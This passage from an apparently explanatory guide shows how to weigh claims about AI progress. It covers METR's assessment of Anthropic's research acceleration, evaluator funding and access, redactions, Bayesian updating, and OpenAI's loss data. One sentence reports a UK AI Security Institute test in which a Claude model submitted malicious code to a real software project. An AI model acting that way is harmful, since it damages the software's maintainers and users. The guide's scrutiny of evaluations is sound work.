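Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the last result. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case 1.4 could be too low for Anthropic. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy. A model that scores 97% has little room to improve, so the index could miss some real progress.

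Anthropic supplied the scores for its unreleased models, and METR neither requested nor received access to run those models itself. Even so, this is far better evidence than Anthropic offered in February. METR (2026) found in May that the February report's conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wasn't adequately supported, and it criticised both the survey's size and its framing. If all 16 had given the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed, since a sample that small would miss them about 5% of the time.

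### 5. Find an outside measurement, and ask who controlled it

A reader can check a claim by looking for a measurement by someone who doesn't profit from the answer, then finding out who paid for it, who controlled access to the model or data, and who could remove parts of the result. Every major evaluator has some tie to the companies it evaluates, if only because developers decide who sees an unreleased model.

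| Evaluator | Main funding | Access to models | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus free use of developers' models | Public models; developers' permission for internal data | Developers can limit access and redact findings |
| Epoch AI | Philanthropic grants and commissioned work | Mostly public models | OpenAI commissioned its FrontierMath benchmark |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Public models; voluntary agreements for unreleased ones | The government also wants these companies to invest in Britain |
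| LMArena | Venture investors and sales of evaluations | Developers submit models, including unreleased ones | It sells services to companies that it ranks |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private benchmarking | Mostly the paid services that customers use | It also has AI companies as customers |

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

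Indirect financial ties are harder to spot. Epoch AI has received much of its funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both LMArena and OpenAI. Neither tie shows that a score is wrong, and both evaluators publish enough about their methods for others to criticise them. The UK AI Security Institute has no shareholders, and it has published results unfavourable to Anthropic, including a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

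Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are usually the best places to check a released model's score, because neither needs the developer's permission to test the model. But only a few evaluators get the access needed to check claims about what happens inside a company, and they have to accept the company's conditions.

#### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic promised METR "employee-like" access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also sets out what independence requires, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and a workspace. METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without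 that conflict review the person's work.

The access had limits, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also stresses. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and before METR had reached any conclusion, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making its models more capable.

Anthropic's right to censor METR has narrowed, but its effect has grown. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier METR review but removed nothing from it. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, but METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.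 METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it did so.

Anthropic says it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. That is plausible, because a rival could use a description of what makes research faster. But outsiders have only a benchmark trend compatible with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's assurance that the withheld evidence supports a figure of about two.

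METR has interests of its own. It acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, which might make it too gentle. It also raises money partly to track recursive self-improvement, so evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes its work look more urgent. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they're less likely to have found only what they were looking for.

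#### Other explanations for the speed-up

Outsiders can also compare METR's finding with measurements that didn't depend on Anthropic's cooperation. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

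This finding supports METR's claim that progress sped up but raises doubts about the cause. In a thread dating from 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning models a year later, in which case AI's help with research would explain much less of the speed-up.

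METR agrees that other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but thinks AI had become the main cause of the acceleration by October 2026. It has ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on this question, so an outsider should be less confident about what caused the acceleration than that it happened.

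### 6. Ask whether the result carries over to ordinary work

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on such verifiable tasks and how well it does on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer can mark, but can't automatically mark a business strategy or a difficult conversation with a client.

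To judge whether a score carries over, ask how someone doing the job would know that the AI had made a mistake, what the mistake would cost, and how many steps have to go right in a row. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a task of 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

This may matter a great deal if the model works alone overnight, but it may not matter much if someone checks the work after each step.

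Ordinary work also mixes skills that benchmarks test separately. An accountant has to read scanned receipts as well as add them up, so a model with an excellent mathematics score could still fail at the job by misreading a receipt.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. So even an accurate capability claim is weak evidence of how soon customers will reorganise their work around AI.

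METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says it is uncertain how far the gains extend to broader work. Two other figures for the company sound more impressive. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

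These numbers don't contradict METR's estimate, because writing code and running experiments are only part of what makes models better. Cotra shows roughly how they could fit together. Some of AI's progress comes from more training compute, so to double the overall pace, research has to produce better methods perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, the labour has to speed up by the square of that amount:

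2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. A factor of 12 for individuals is therefore compatible with a factor of two for the company.

Still, the polls are unreliable. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR calls the result very loose evidence. People can also be badly wrong about their own productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's 2025 experiment, found that programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may not have become better at judging how much time the tools save.

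Kwa calculates that the eightfold increase in lines of code implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast, but he assumes that each new line is as useful and concise as the old ones. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the increase disappears. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his modelling.

### 7. Set a confidence level, and decide what would change it

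Put a probability on the restated claim before looking at who made it, then update it. Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if it's true ÷ chance of hearing it if it's false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Say a claim starts at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. If a disinterested speaker would make the claim nine times as often when it's true as when it's false, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. A speaker who profits from the claim might make it only 1.5 times as often when it's true, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If an independent test then confirms the claim, and confirmation is six times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, the odds become

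1 × 1.5 × 6 = 9 to 1.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 50% |
| A disinterested speaker makes the claim | 9 | 90% |
| An interested speaker makes the claim | 1.5 | 60% |
| An interested speaker makes it and an independent test confirms it | 1.5 × 6 = 9 | 90% |

The ratios are invented, but they show why a financial interest isn't a reason to reject a claim. The interested speaker's statement still raised the probability slightly, and a good test raised it to the same level as the disinterested speaker's word did. The interested speaker's statement would count against the claim only if the speaker made it more often when the claim was false than when it was true.

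The second piece of evidence has to be independent, though. If the test only repeats the company's own figures, its ratio might be 1.5 instead of 6, which would make the odds 2.25 to 1 and the probability 69%.

METR's assessment is somewhere between these cases. METR chose its own methods, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal records, but Anthropic supplied the scores. A reasonable reader might assign these probabilities:

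- **95%** that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably, because Anthropic and METR agree and the company had a reason to play it down in August.
- **75%** that its models have been improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, since most but not all ways of analysing the index support this.
- **50%** that they have been improving at least twice as fast.
- **65%** that AI is the main cause of the current acceleration, given METR's judgement and the rival explanation about reasoning models.
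- **25%** that progress on open-ended work has sped up by as much as progress on well-specified tasks, because nobody seems to have measured it.

These are judgements, and another careful reader could differ by 10 or 15 percentage points on most of them. Deciding in advance what would change them is more important. If Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027, a one-off jump becomes a poor explanation. A rise of about 15 points would suggest that the acceleration was temporary. If the pace increases again, AI's growing help with research becomes a better explanation than a single improvement from reasoning training.

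That test will be hard to run if models reach the top of the available benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November study of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Publishing Anthropic's redacted evidence would help more, as would a similar assessment of another developer.

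### OpenAI's loss record

The same steps work on a claim that is mostly data. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

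A checkable version of the claim is that OpenAI's models improved at predicting this particular text about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Even if true, this wouldn't show that their usefulness grew at the same rate.

OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, so evidence of rapid progress was well timed for investors. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the figures also gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for agreeing when to slow down. No public prospectus seems to be available yet for comparison.

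The test text came from OpenAI's code. Keeping it private makes it less likely that the models saw the answers in training, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. METR recalculated the trend from OpenAI's published numbers. This checked the arithmetic but not the measurements, so it is much weaker evidence than an independent test.

The sudden change may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the earlier rate of improvement was unusually low and the later one unusually high, and neither is a good guide to 2027.

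Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Jared Kaplan (2026) makes the same objection for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and published its own loss curve in reply.

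A reader can therefore reasonably be about 90% confident that OpenAI's model loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, but no more than 30% confident that it will keep falling at that rate through 2027. Another year of figures would test the forecast, and an outside evaluator could test the measurement by running the same models on its own private text.
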